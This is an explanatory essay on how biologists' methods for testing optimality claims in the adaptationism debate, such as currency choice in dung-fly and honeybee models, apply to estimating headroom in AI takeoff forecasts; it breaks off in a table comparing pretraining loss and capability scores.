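# Testing claims that learning systems are near optimal: what the adaptationism debate teaches AI forecasting

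## What does it mean to call a learning system near optimal, and why do forecasters care?

A learning system is any system that gets better at a task through experience, such as an animal's brain or an artificial neural network. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on data. Calling a learning system near optimal means claiming that its performance on a stated measure is within a small, stated factor of the best that any system could reach under stated constraints.

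People who forecast AI claim that brains, computer chips or learning algorithms are near optimal because the remaining room for improvement limits how far AI could advance once AI systems do the research themselves. Evolutionary biologists have debated similar claims for longer. Adaptationism is a family of views that give natural selection the leading role in explaining organisms' traits, and adaptationists have often treated an eye or a foraging habit as the best available solution to a problem. Critics objected, and over several decades of dispute biologists worked out what evidence could support or refute such a claim.

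### Units of computation and progress

The usual unit of computation in AI is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Training runs differ so much in size that forecasters compare them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites estimates by the research institute Epoch AI that OpenAI used about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP to train its language model GPT-2 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, which followed about four years later. The difference is a factor of roughly 10,000, or four OOMs.

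Training computation alone understates the advance, because researchers also learned to get more out of each operation. Effective compute includes both gains by multiplying training computation by the efficiency gained from better software. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that between GPT-2 and GPT-4, software efficiency grew 5-fold to 50-fold and effective compute grew 100,000-fold to a million-fold. They reported that training computation was growing about 4.5-fold a year and software efficiency about threefold, so effective compute was growing more than tenfold a year.

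The software multiplier comes from comparing how much compute two training methods need to reach the same performance. If an old method needs C FLOP and a new one needs C/f(C), *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) defines the new method's compute-equivalent gain as f(C). A method that needs 10²⁴ FLOP where its predecessor needed 10²⁵ has a gain of ten. The gain can depend on C, so a method may have a gain of ten in a large run and barely more than one in a small run.

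We also need a way to measure performance. Language models are first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly they predict text that was not in the training data. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. One takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averages the results. Lower loss is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, while one that always gave it a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.30. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), regards this measure as the key to understanding progress in AI in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

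Loss is an incomplete measure, though. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Loss also can't reach zero, because text is never fully predictable, and nobody knows how low it can go. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this "unknown floor" among the difficulties that Pachocki himself names. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022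 through 2025, but without knowing the floor, nobody can calculate how much further it can fall. Forecasters call the improvement still possible before a limit "headroom", and usually measure it in orders of magnitude (OOMs).

### Four meanings of "optimal"

The physicist Bialek (2026) insists in *Optimization principles, revisited* that anyone who calls something the best of all possibilities must specify what "best" means and what is possible. The currency is the quantity that a system is supposed to maximise or minimise, such as joules per operation, and a constraint is anything that limits the available designs. Even with the currency and constraints specified, "optimal" can mean at least four things.

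A global optimum is the design with the best value of the currency among all the designs that the constraints permit. A local optimum is better than every design that a small change to it could produce, though it may be much worse than a distant one. When people care about several measures at once, the Pareto frontier is the set of designs that nobody can improve on one measure without making them worse on another. A design can also be within a factor k of the best. If the measure is energy use and k = 2, for instance, the design uses at most twice the minimum energy.

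An example with invented numbers shows how much these meanings can differ. Suppose engineers could build three very different machines for the same task, and any small change to one of them would make it both slower and more expensive to run.

| Design | Tasks per hour | Joules per task |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 10 |
| C | 30 | 12 |

If the currency is joules per task, B is the global optimum, C is within a factor of 1.2 of it, and A uses five times as much energy as B. If the currency is speed, A is the best and C is less than a third as fast. A and B are both on the Pareto frontier, but C is not, because B is faster and uses less energy. C is still a local optimum on both measures, so a process that moves only by small improvements would stop there, and an engineer who compared C only with its near variants would find nothing better. If the currency is speed divided by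 energy, B scores 4, C scores 2.5 and A scores 2, so A ranks last even though it is on the Pareto frontier.

Forecasters need the factor-k meaning because it converts into headroom. A system within a factor k of the best has at most log₁₀(k) OOMs left, which is 0.3 OOMs for a factor of two and six for a factor of a million. A system can be a local optimum, or be on the Pareto frontier, and still have any amount of headroom in a particular currency.

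Bialek describes how biologists and physicists quantified such a claim for H1, a neuron in the fly's visual system that responds to movement across a wide field of view. From a single response, an experimenter can tell a shift of 0.12 degrees from one of 0.24 degrees about 75% of the time. Physics limits how well any detector behind the same eye could do, because the lenses blur the image and photons arrive at random moments. The researchers calculated this limit from the measured noise of the fly's receptor cells and found that the neuron came within a factor of two of it for about the first 30 milliseconds of the response. The result is impressive, but it covers only one neuron, one task and one short stretch of time, and it takes the fly's lenses and receptors as given.

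A small k can also be easy to achieve. Bialek reports calculations of how much information an array of light receptors captures from a scene. A regular lattice did best, but over a wide range of conditions, placing the same number of receptors completely at random was only a few per cent worse. Because many arrangements are near optimal on this measure, we learn very little about the process that produced a real retina by finding that it is one of them.

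### From headroom to takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote of a fast takeoff that might last minutes, hours or days. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill consider that very unlikely in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), partly because training a new model takes about three months, but they take seriously a takeoff lasting months or years.

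One route to it is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI-made software improvements drive accelerating progress while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. "Software" here includes learning algorithms, training data and techniques for using a finished model. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model the process as a loop in which better software supplies more research labour, which then finds further software improvements.

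How far the loop can run depends on the headroom left when AI matches human researchers. Suppose the limit lies eight OOMs beyond present software (another invented figure). If matching human researchers takes seven of those OOMs, one is left for takeoff, but if it takes two, six are left.

Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* links the brain's energy efficiency to the speed of AI takeoff. If the brain is about six orders of magnitude (OOMs) short of the practical physical limits on energy efficiency, chips should have about six OOMs of improvement left after AI reaches parity with the brain. Those gains might take two decades at the ordinary pace, but an intelligence explosion could compress them into much less time. If the brain is already close to the limits, as Cannell concludes, reaching parity exhausts most of the possible gains and takeoff is slower. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting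 Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) applies the same reasoning to effective compute but concludes that large gains remain, with a rough estimate of 13 OOMs from software alone.

A distant limit allows more total progress and gives progress more time to accelerate, which raises its top speed. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so Davidson and Houlden count one order of magnitude (OOM) as about a year of AI progress. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that three OOMs have been enough for a step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

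Neither half of the argument is conclusive. Plenty of headroom does not guarantee a large takeoff, since improvements may become harder to find faster than AI adds researchers (forecasters summarise this balance in a parameter called r), and regulation could slow progress long before it reaches physical limits. Conversely, a system can be at the limit on one measure and far from it on another. Cannell treats energy, space, speed, circuits and data as separate kinds of efficiency, and does not directly address how well the brain's learned algorithms suit important tasks. A brain that used the minimum energy for each operation could still be running a method that needs a thousand times more operations than necessary. A limit on energy per operation also does not limit total computation, because a company can buy more chips and electricity.

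### Three optimisers and one kind of test

The things that forecasters judge come from three different processes. Natural selection made brains, gradient-based training sets the weights of neural networks, and human researchers design the chips, the networks and the training methods.

Natural selection acts on inherited variation. New variants arise whether or not they help, and they spread when their carriers leave more offspring. Selection favours learning ability only through its net effect on reproduction, after accounting for the food and growth it requires and the risks it brings, and every intermediate form has to be a viable animal. Gradient-based training calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, shifts all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats. People choose the loss in advance, so we know what training optimises, whereas biologists usually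 have to infer what selection optimises. Researchers, unlike the other two processes, can work out why a design fails, abandon it, and start again from a very different one. They are limited by the time, money and computation available for experiments.

Brains and software also face different constraints. Software can easily use weight sharing, the reuse of one adjustable number in many parts of a network, but brains cannot, as MacAskill and Moorhouse note. A brain could therefore be the best possible under biological constraints and still fall well short of the best possible program. Natural selection has shaped brains before they start to learn, whereas artificial networks often start from random weights, a contrast that *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) takes as its starting point. If a child learns from fewer examples than a network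 does, selection may explain part of the difference.

Selection and training resemble each other in some ways. Bialek expects both evolution and learning to proceed mostly by small changes guided by performance, and either can get stuck on a local optimum if the landscape of possible designs has many peaks. The link is sometimes exact. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) cites a result that one model of reinforcement learning turns, in the limit of continuous time, into the replicator equations, which describe how selection changes the frequencies of competing variants. But a result about one model would be a weak basis for treating language models as organisms.

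The biologists' methods of testing do not need that foundation, and they can be reduced to four questions. Was the currency fixed in advance? Do the constraints hold for the system being forecast? What rival hypothesis predicts something different? Is the fit quantitative and uniform across cases? Biologists did not devise these questions for AI. The argument for applying them to AI is that all four concern the relation between a measured performance and a calculated best, and this relation is the same whatever process produced the system.

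An old example comes from insect vision. A compound eye is an array of small lenses. Narrower lenses give the insect more pixels but also spread the light more, which blurs each pixel. For lenses of width d on a head of radius R, each pixel covers an angle of about d/R, and the blur is about λ/d, where λ is the wavelength of light. Resolution is best when the two are about equal, which gives d ≈ √(λR). Bialek recounts that the physiologist Horace Barlow measured insects of many sizes at a museum in Cambridge and found that lens width does grow with the square root of head radius. Neither the calculation nor the measurement involves genes, so the same procedure would work equally well on eyes built by engineers.

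Conclusions about one optimiser do not carry over to another. An insect eye at the limit of optics is no evidence that gradient-based training finds the best weights. General impressions of an optimiser are also a poor guide to how close its own products are to optimal. Some people think it obvious that evolution reaches optima, because it has had a billion years, and others think it impossible, because environments keep changing. In Bialek's experience, evidence from specific cases does little to change either view. AI forecasts contain similar arguments. Davidson and colleagues expect software to surpass the brain partly because evolution is a blind search, which is a reason to suspect room for improvement but not a measure of it.

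Forecasters also have fewer systems to measure than Barlow, who could check his formula against many species. They have only the human brain and a few families of language models that share much of their design.

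## What was the adaptationism debate about?

Both sides of the adaptationism debate accepted that natural selection explains intricate organs such as the eye. They disagreed about how much else it explains, and about what a biologist has to show before attributing a particular trait to selection.

### Fisher, Wright and the 1960s

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism*, the central idea of Ronald Fisher's 1930 book *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* is that selection is the only important influence on how traits evolve. Sewall Wright, another founder of population genetics, argued from 1931 onwards that other causes matter too, including genetic drift, the random change that occurs because populations are finite. In a small population, a variant can spread just because its carriers happened to leave more offspring. Biologists studying the same animals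 could side with either man. In the 1950s, for example, Arthur Cain and Philip Sheppard published an explanation of the visible traits of land snails that competed with Maxime Lamotte's.

Two developments in the 1960s made both positions more precise. One was the spread of models that treat a trait as a strategy and calculate which strategy selection would favour. *Extraordinary Sex Ratios* (Hamilton, 1967) started from Fisher's explanation of why most species produce about as many males as females. When males are rarer, a newborn male has better mating prospects than a newborn female. Parents with a genetic tendency to produce sons therefore have more grandchildren, and the tendency spreads. Its advantage fades as the numbers even out. The same reasoning applies when females are rarer, so the equilibrium is 1:1.

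Hamilton pointed out that this argument assumes competition for mates across the whole population. In some insects, a few mothers lay their eggs on one host, and the offspring mate there before the daughters fly off. Brothers then compete with each other for mates, so a mother gains little from extra sons. If n mothers share a host, the stable proportion of sons in Hamilton's basic model is (n − 1)/2n, which is 25% for two mothers, 45% for ten, and close to 50% for a large number. For a lone mother the formula gives zero, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilise her daughters. These numbers follow from selection alone, without drift or the details of development.

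The other development was the neutral theory of molecular evolution. In *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level*, Kimura (1968) averaged the rates at which mammalian proteins had changed and found about one substitution (the replacement of one variant by another throughout a population) every 28 million years in a chain of 100 amino acids. Across a mammal's whole genome, that rate implies roughly one substitution every two years. J. B. S. Haldane had estimated that selection produces about one every 300 generations, because each replacement requires carriers of the old variant to die or fail to breed. Even for a species with a new generation every year, Kimura's rate is about 150 times Haldane's. Kimura concluded that many of the mutations must be neutral, spreading by drift without helping or harming their carriers.

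Hamilton was explaining behaviour and Kimura was explaining molecular evolution, so both could be right. Many adaptationists now concede that selection has little influence on important aspects of DNA and protein evolution. Kimura's work still matters for the later debate because it showed that a calculation could support an argument for chance.

### The spandrels paper

Some of the strongest concerns about evidence came from biologists who favoured selective explanations. Williams complained in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) that biologists had no generally accepted way to establish what a trait is for, and relied largely on taste and intuition. Maynard Smith started his 1978 review of optimisation methods from Lewontin's criticisms of them, and thought the most damaging was the difficulty of testing.

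The best-known attack appeared a year later, in Gould and Lewontin's *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979). In St Mark's Basilica in Venice, the rounded arches beneath a dome leave tapering triangular surfaces where they meet, which Gould and Lewontin called spandrels. These surfaces are a by-product of putting a dome on arches, but artists filled them with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the architect designed the building around them. A biological spandrel is likewise a by-product of how an organism is built, even if the organism now uses it for something. Its present usefulness therefore doesn't show why it exists.

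The "Panglossian" in the title refers to Dr Pangloss, who in Voltaire's *Candide* thinks noses exist to hold up spectacles. Gould and Lewontin accused adaptationists of reasoning similarly. In their account, an adaptationist divides an organism into traits and proposes an adaptive story for each. If a trait falls short of the ideal, the adaptationist blames a trade-off with some other useful trait, so the shortfall also counts as a product of adaptation. If the story fails, the adaptationist tries another. Each story might be testable, but no result would count against the belief that some adaptive story is correct.

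Gould and Lewontin wanted biologists to consider other explanations from the start:

- **Chance.** A less favourable variant can become universal through drift, and a favourable mutation can disappear while it is still rare. A small group that founds a new population may also carry an unrepresentative sample of genes.
- **Selection on something else.** One gene can affect several traits, and some body parts change shape as a side effect of a change in overall size. The human chin may be a by-product of how two regions of the face grow.
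- **History.** Mammalian embryos still develop gill arches because these have become part of the process that builds the rest of the body.
- **Several equally good solutions.** Selection can explain why insects and their relatives evolved a rapid turnover of generations at least three times without explaining every difference between the three versions.

These rival hypotheses need evidence just as the adaptive ones do, because showing that a trait could be a by-product does not establish that it is one.

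### How adaptationists replied

Mayr (1983), in *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?*, agreed with many of the criticisms but thought they applied only to a badly conducted version of the programme, one that explains each trait in isolation. He argued that selection acts on whole individuals, so a poor trait can survive as part of a successful animal. He also didn't expect selection to produce perfect organisms. Darwin had already written that selection makes an organism only as good as its competitors, or slightly better. The native species of New Zealand, for example, were well matched to one another, but invading species quickly displaced them.

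Mayr answered the charge that adaptationists replace one failed story with another by saying that all scientists try a new hypothesis when the last one fails. Researchers studying how birds navigate, for example, had investigated the sun, the stars, magnetism and smell in turn. Asking what a trait is for had also been productive. William Harvey's question about why veins have valves helped him discover the circulation of the blood. Some adaptive hypotheses also pass demanding tests. Unrelated fleas that live on the same kind of mammal often evolve similar bristles, and the pattern is reliable enough that a specialist can look at a new species of flea and correctly describe some features of its host.

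Mayr's rule for choosing between selection and chance is harder to defend. He thought that nobody could prove that a trait arose by chance, whereas a biologist could make selection probable by showing that it would favour the trait. He concluded that biologists should try every selective explanation first and attribute to chance only what those explanations leave unexplained. But selection might favour a trait that arose as a by-product, which was the point of the spandrels. Biologists who follow the rule also don't compare how well the two explanations predict the data. Kimura had compared a measured rate with the rate that selection could sustain, without first ruling out every adaptive explanation.

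Geoffrey Parker and John Maynard Smith defended optimality models in 1990. One objection to these models is that an organism's genetics can keep it from reaching the optimum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Parker and Maynard Smith the standard adaptationist answer, which is that new mutations eventually remove such obstacles. That requires the right mutations to appear while the environment stays stable, and only observation can show how often this happens. Maynard Smith also argued that optimality models can be useful even if nature does not optimise. Biologists can use a model to test their beliefs about the sources of selection and the constraints, without trying to prove that the animal is optimal. But he accepted that the method would be useless if organisms were not reasonably well adapted.

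### Three kinds of adaptationism

*Three Kinds of Adaptationism* (Godfrey-Smith, 2001) draws a distinction that makes much of the argument easier to follow. Empirical adaptationism is the claim that selection is so powerful and widespread, and so little constrained by the available variation, that biologists can largely predict and explain evolution from selection alone. Explanatory adaptationism is the claim that the apparent design of organisms is the central problem of biology and that selection solves it. Methodological adaptationism is the advice that the best way to study organisms is to look for adaptation and good design.

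None of these views implies another, and Godfrey-Smith gives examples of people who hold one without another. He conjectures that Richard Dawkins accepts the explanatory view and rejects the empirical one. If selection accounted for only 1% of molecular change, Dawkins could reply that this is the 1% that produces eyes and wings. Williams may have accepted the empirical view and rejected the methodological one, since he favoured selective explanations but called adaptation an "onerous" concept that biologists should invoke only when they must. A biologist can also consistently doubt that selection dominates and still begin every study by looking for an adaptation. If constraints are hard to observe directly, the biologist can calculate the optimum first and use the organism's departure from it as a clue to the constraints.

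According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mayr accepted the explanatory and methodological views but explicitly rejected the empirical one. This helps explain why he could agree with so much of the spandrels paper. Gould and Lewontin attacked both the claim that selection is all-powerful and the practice of looking for adaptations first, and Mayr defended only the practice.

The three views also need different kinds of support. Godfrey-Smith doubts that biologists can test explanatory adaptationism directly, because it depends partly on which questions people consider important. A record of discoveries can support methodological adaptationism. Empirical adaptationism needs a comparison between selection and other causes. *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism* (Orzack and Sober, 1994) proposed one such test for models that include only selection. But Zhang argued in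 2022 that it is virtually impossible to test empirical adaptationism as a whole without arbitrary choices.

Success with the method gives some support to the empirical claim, but Godfrey-Smith warns about how researchers choose their cases. Maynard Smith observed that biologists generally pick traits for which neutral evolution is already implausible. Success with those traits is weak evidence about the rest of the organism. The same caution applies to Bialek's fly neuron, which researchers did not choose at random from all the circuits they could have measured.

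### Strong and weak uses of a model

An optimality model can also describe selection correctly even when the organism isn't optimal. To build one, a biologist specifies the possible values of a trait and how each value affects reproductive success, then calculates which value selection would make most common given enough time. *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* (Potochnik 2008) distinguishes two claims someone might make with the result.

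In the strong use, the biologist claims that the model represents every important influence on the trait. This is true only if the model is right about the possible values and their effects, the population has had time to reach equilibrium, and selection is the only important cause. The prediction should then match the observations exactly, and even a small discrepancy counts against the claim. In the weak use, the biologist claims only that the model correctly describes the part that selection played. The model can then succeed even if drift or an unmodelled constraint has pushed the trait away from the predicted value, within limits.

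Potochnik illustrates the difference with *Nasonia vitripennis*, a wasp that lays its eggs in other insects. John Werren had extended Hamilton's reasoning to a female who lays in a host that already contains another female's brood. If the first brood is large, the second female's sons will have many unrelated females to mate with, so she should produce more sons. If it is small, she should produce mostly daughters. Steven Orzack tested the prediction in 1986 and found a poor fit. The sex ratios differed significantly from the predicted values and varied a good deal. He suggested that the second female detects a chemical signal left by the first and responds to it imprecisely, and that a small first brood leaves a signal too weak for her to notice.

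The model failed as a claim that the wasps' sex ratios are optimal. Orzack still considered Hamilton's theory a useful guide to the pressures on the wasps, and the pattern of errors gave him a new hypothesis to test. Potochnik argues that biologists usually intend the weak use, since they seldom check whether a trait has reached its optimum. The success of many such models would show that selection often plays some role, but not that most traits, or even the modeled traits, are optimal.

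### What a forecast needs

The distinctions these biologists and philosophers drew also apply to AI forecasts, though none of them was writing about such forecasts. A forecaster, too, can treat optimality as either a working assumption or a fact.

Assuming that the brain is efficient, to see what follows, is a methodological stance. A neuroscientist might calculate which arrangement of nerve fibres would use the least energy, compare it with a real brain, and learn something whether or not the two agree. But the empirical claim that the brain is efficient could be false even if the assumption had led to many discoveries.

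Only the empirical claim supports a forecast. Someone who assumes the brain is within a small factor k of the best has also assumed that little headroom remains, so a forecast built on that repeats the assumption. Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* makes the empirical claim and offers calculations to support it, so his forecast depends on whether those calculations are right.

Even success in Potochnik's strong sense would show only that a trait is a local optimum, and engineers don't have to start from where the population was. A forecaster therefore needs an estimate of k that compares the brain with the designs available to engineers, and a perfect fit to a biological model doesn't provide one.

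The critics of adaptationism don't provide one either. Gould and Lewontin gave reasons why organisms might fall short of the best design, and Darwin's remark about competitors suggests that selection often doesn't have to reach it. But neither argument shows how large the shortfall is, so a forecaster who infers from them that the brain is far from the limit is also guessing at k. Forecasters can at least avoid the general question of whether selection optimises most traits, which Zhang considers almost impossible to test. They only need to know how close one system comes to the limit on one measure.

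## How does the choice of currency decide whether something looks optimal?

Whether a system comes within a small factor k of the best depends on the currency. Biologists have studied this in animals whose options are simple enough to calculate.

### The parts of an optimality model

In his 1978 review, Maynard Smith set out what an optimality model contains. The strategy set is everything the organism could do, such as every possible proportion of sons. The currency ranks those options. The constraints determine how much of the currency each option yields. For example, the distance to the nest limits how often a bird can feed its chicks. The model also includes an assumption about inheritance, usually that offspring resemble their parents closely enough for the best option to spread.

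The inheritance assumption often goes unstated, but it can change what looks optimal. Hamilton's sex-ratio formula assumes that genes pass through both sons and daughters. A gene on the Y chromosome passes only from father to son, so selection on that gene alone favours males who father only sons, even if the population shrinks as a result.

Maynard Smith also discussed the broader criticism that no theory guarantees that evolution maximises anything, so calculating an optimum cannot replace a proper genetic model. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch examined two modern attempts to show that selection maximises fitness (roughly, an organism's expected contribution to later generations). He concluded that neither establishes a biologically significant principle. He thinks biologists would do better to look for principles that hold under particular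 conditions, and then show that evolution met those conditions.

### Dung flies and the marginal value theorem

Male yellow dung flies gather around fresh cow dung, where females come to lay their eggs. A male who catches a female copulates with her and then guards her while she lays. If she has already mated, his sperm gradually displaces the previous male's.

Geoffrey Parker measured the displacement by sterilising some males with radiation, so that eggs they fertilised never hatched. He mated females with one sterile and one normal male, interrupted the second copulation after different lengths of time, and counted the eggs that hatched. The second male's share rose quickly at first and then levelled off. Each extra minute therefore gains a male less than the one before, and it delays his search for the next female. Searching and guarding took about 156 minutes per female.

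Let G(t) be the share of eggs a male fertilises if he copulates for t minutes, and let T be the time he spends searching and guarding. If the currency is eggs fertilised per minute, he should choose t to maximise

R(t) = G(t) / (T + t).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for the best time, t*:

G′(t*) = G(t*) / (T + t*).

The left side is the rate at which he is still gaining eggs from this female, and the right side is his average rate over the whole cycle. He should leave when the first rate falls to the second. Eric Charnov published this result in 1976 as the marginal value theorem, for animals that feed in successive patches. Parker and Stuart reached it independently the same year.

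The solution can also be drawn, with time on the horizontal axis and the curve G(t) starting from zero. The slope of a straight line from a point T minutes to the left of zero to the curve is the male's average rate. The steepest such line is the tangent, which touches the curve at t*. If T grows, the point moves left, the tangent becomes shallower and t* increases, so a male who needs longer to find his next mate should stay longer with this one.

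With Parker's measurements, the predicted time was 41 minutes. The flies copulated for about 36 minutes on average.

We can estimate how much a male loses by leaving five minutes early with an invented curve, G(t) = A(1 − e^(−0.0635t)), where A is the share of eggs he would win with unlimited time. When T is 156, the optimum is 41 minutes for any value of A. A male who stops at 36 minutes achieves about 99.5% of the best possible rate, compared with 87% if he stops at 20 minutes and 83% if he stops at 100. On this curve, the flies' timing is 12% below the prediction, but they are within a factor of about 1.005 of the best value of the currency. Smooth curves are nearly flat close to their peaks, so a small k is compatible with a noticeable error in behaviour.

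The verdict depends on counting eggs per minute. If the currency were eggs per female, a male should continue until he gained nothing more, and 36 minutes would look too short. Parker had good reason to include time, because a male who finishes sooner can go on to mate with another female.

### Honeybees and a disputed currency

A honeybee collects nectar in her crop, a pouch in front of her stomach, and often flies home before it is full. Each extra drop adds weight, so she uses more energy on the rest of her flight, although returning with a partial load looks wasteful when she has already made the journey out.

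In *Honeybees Maximize Efficiency by Not Filling Their Crop* (1985), Paul Schmid-Hempel, Alejandro Kacelnik and Alasdair Houston compared two currencies, net energy gained per unit of time and net energy gained per unit of energy spent. They called the second one efficiency.

An example with invented numbers shows why the predictions differ. Suppose each flower provides 4 joules, the journey to the flowers and back takes 100 seconds, and each flower adds 10 seconds. A trip to n flowers uses 4 + 0.4n + 0.01n² joules, where the last term is the extra energy needed to carry a growing load of nectar.

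| Flowers visited | Joules collected | Joules spent | Seconds | Net joules per second | Net joules per joule spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 16.0 | 300 | 0.213 | 4.00 |
| 54 | 216 | 54.8 | 640 | 0.252 | 2.94 |

A bee that maximises her net rate should visit 54 flowers, while one that maximises efficiency should visit only 20. An observer who sees a bee leave after 20 flowers would call her optimal if the currency is efficiency, but 15% short of the best rate if the currency is net rate.

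Schmid-Hempel and his colleagues let bees forage on artificial flowers and varied the flight time between flowers. In a model like the one above, both currencies predict lighter loads when flights are longer, because the bee carries each drop for more time. The researchers therefore had to compare the sizes of the loads to distinguish between the currencies. The bees' loads were much closer to the predictions from efficiency.

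If biologists expected bees to maximise their net rate, found that they didn't, and then switched to a currency that fitted, they did what Gould and Lewontin accused adaptationists of doing. But the way foraging wears bees out gives a separate reason to expect them to maximise efficiency. In 1982, three years before the crop-load study, Neukirch reported that a worker's lifespan depends on how much she flies, as if she could fly only a fixed total amount. If she can use only E joules in her lifetime, and each trip uses C joules and brings in a net gain of G − C, she makes E/C trips and brings her colony E(G − C)/C in total. She therefore provides most by maximising efficiency, (G − C)/C. If she instead had a fixed number of hours, perhaps because predators were the main danger, the same argument would favour the net rate.

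Both risks can operate together. Suppose a trip that takes T seconds and C joules uses up αT + βC of a bee's life. Her lifetime contribution is then proportional to (G − C)/(αT + βC). This reduces to the net rate when β is zero and to efficiency when α is zero. With the invented numbers above, adjusting α and β could make any load between 20 and 54 flowers the optimum. Choosing them to match the observed loads would therefore explain nothing, but a biologist could make a testable prediction by measuring them from forager deaths.

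Schmid-Hempel later provided some evidence of this kind. He and Wolf attached small weights to workers and found that heavy loads shortened their lives as foragers. There was also another possible explanation for the early returns. José Núñez had suggested that bees come home with partly filled crops to exchange information with nestmates about the food source, a benefit that neither energy currency includes.

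### Why a proxy needs outside evidence

Biologists can rarely count an animal's descendants, so most currencies are proxies for fitness. Orzack and Sober point out that the right measure depends on the trait, and report that many modellers study feeding and sex ratios because these seem so clearly tied to evolutionary success that selection must produce a stable result. Even a clear tie to success can leave the currency undecided. In the honeybee case, everyone agreed that collecting energy was good for the colony, but that did not settle whether to divide the energy collected by the time spent or by the energy spent.

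A proxy is also easier to replace than most other parts of a model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, empirical adaptationists justify such replacements on the grounds that our knowledge of nature is always imperfect. They are sometimes right, plausibly so in the case of the bees. But any behaviour is optimal under some objective, so finding one that fits is not enough. The proxy needs evidence beyond the behaviour it is supposed to explain, such as survival records or the number of young that a colony raises.

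The dung flies' currency is a safer proxy for fitness, because fertilising eggs is a large part of a male's reproductive success. A worker bee's energy efficiency affects reproduction only through her own survival and the growth of a colony in which she normally leaves no offspring, so there are more steps to check between the proxy and fitness.

### Currencies for learning systems

People who compare learning systems use at least six currencies.

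| Currency | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Error in predicting unseen text | Later training, and what the finished model can do with a long answer |
| Benchmark score | Success on a fixed set of tasks | Other tasks, and usually the cost of each success |
| Joules per operation | Energy used for one step of arithmetic | How many steps a task takes |
| Training computation | Operations used in a training run | The cost of running the model, and of the experiments behind its design |
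| Number of examples | Data needed to reach a given level | Computation spent on each example, and anything present before learning began |
| Money | Price of training or using a system | Whether a low price reflects a better design or just cheaper chips |

A developer can often improve one measure of efficiency at the expense of another. Suppose model X takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train and 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce each token of output, while model Y takes twice as much to train and half as much per token. X is more efficient in training computation. Once each has produced 10¹³ tokens, their total computation is equal, and after that Y's total is lower. A developer who is short of text can also train on the same documents several times, which requires fewer examples but more computation.

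Takeoff forecasts are about how much AI research AI systems can do, so research output has the role in them that fitness has in the biologists' models. Each currency in the table is a proxy for research output. This is an analogy, but the reason for demanding outside evidence still applies. If a forecaster picks a currency because it makes a system look close to its limit, the result is not evidence of how much research remains possible.

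Pretraining loss is arguably a useful proxy for model performance. Pachocki wants developers to use it as a common measure, and Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool because it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Raschka finds it striking how well a measure of next-token prediction still tracks the performance people perceive in practice.

Losses are hard to compare across models because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, they depend on the training data and on the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. For example, two models might predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 20. If one divides the passage into 25 tokens and the other into 20 longer tokens, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. OpenAI changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz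 relays a concern that the company's published graph may not correct for the change.

Benchmarks avoid that difficulty, but their scores have a ceiling. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores 25%. The newsletter Understanding AI reports scores of 32.4% for GPT-2, 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. GPT-4.1 was therefore within a factor of about 1.03 of the best possible score. With MMLU score as the currency, it was near optimal, but that would be a terrible basis for a forecast because the limit comes from the exam.

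One response is to combine many tests, as Epoch AI does in the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, but the result still depends on the mix of tests. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable led 167 to 164. A forecaster interested in AI that writes its own training code might reasonably prefer the software score, but should choose it before seeing which model scores higher.

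An index of this kind also has no obvious maximum, and its scores can't be compared as ratios, so a model that scores 160 isn't twice as capable as one that scores 80. Forecasters can use the index to rank models and follow trends, but they can't calculate k or convert a gap into orders of magnitude without further assumptions.

### GPT-4o and o3

Other models besides OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had similar losses but very different capability scores. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of Kaplan's article, lists approximate losses alongside scores on the AECI, a capability index that Anthropic uses.

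| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
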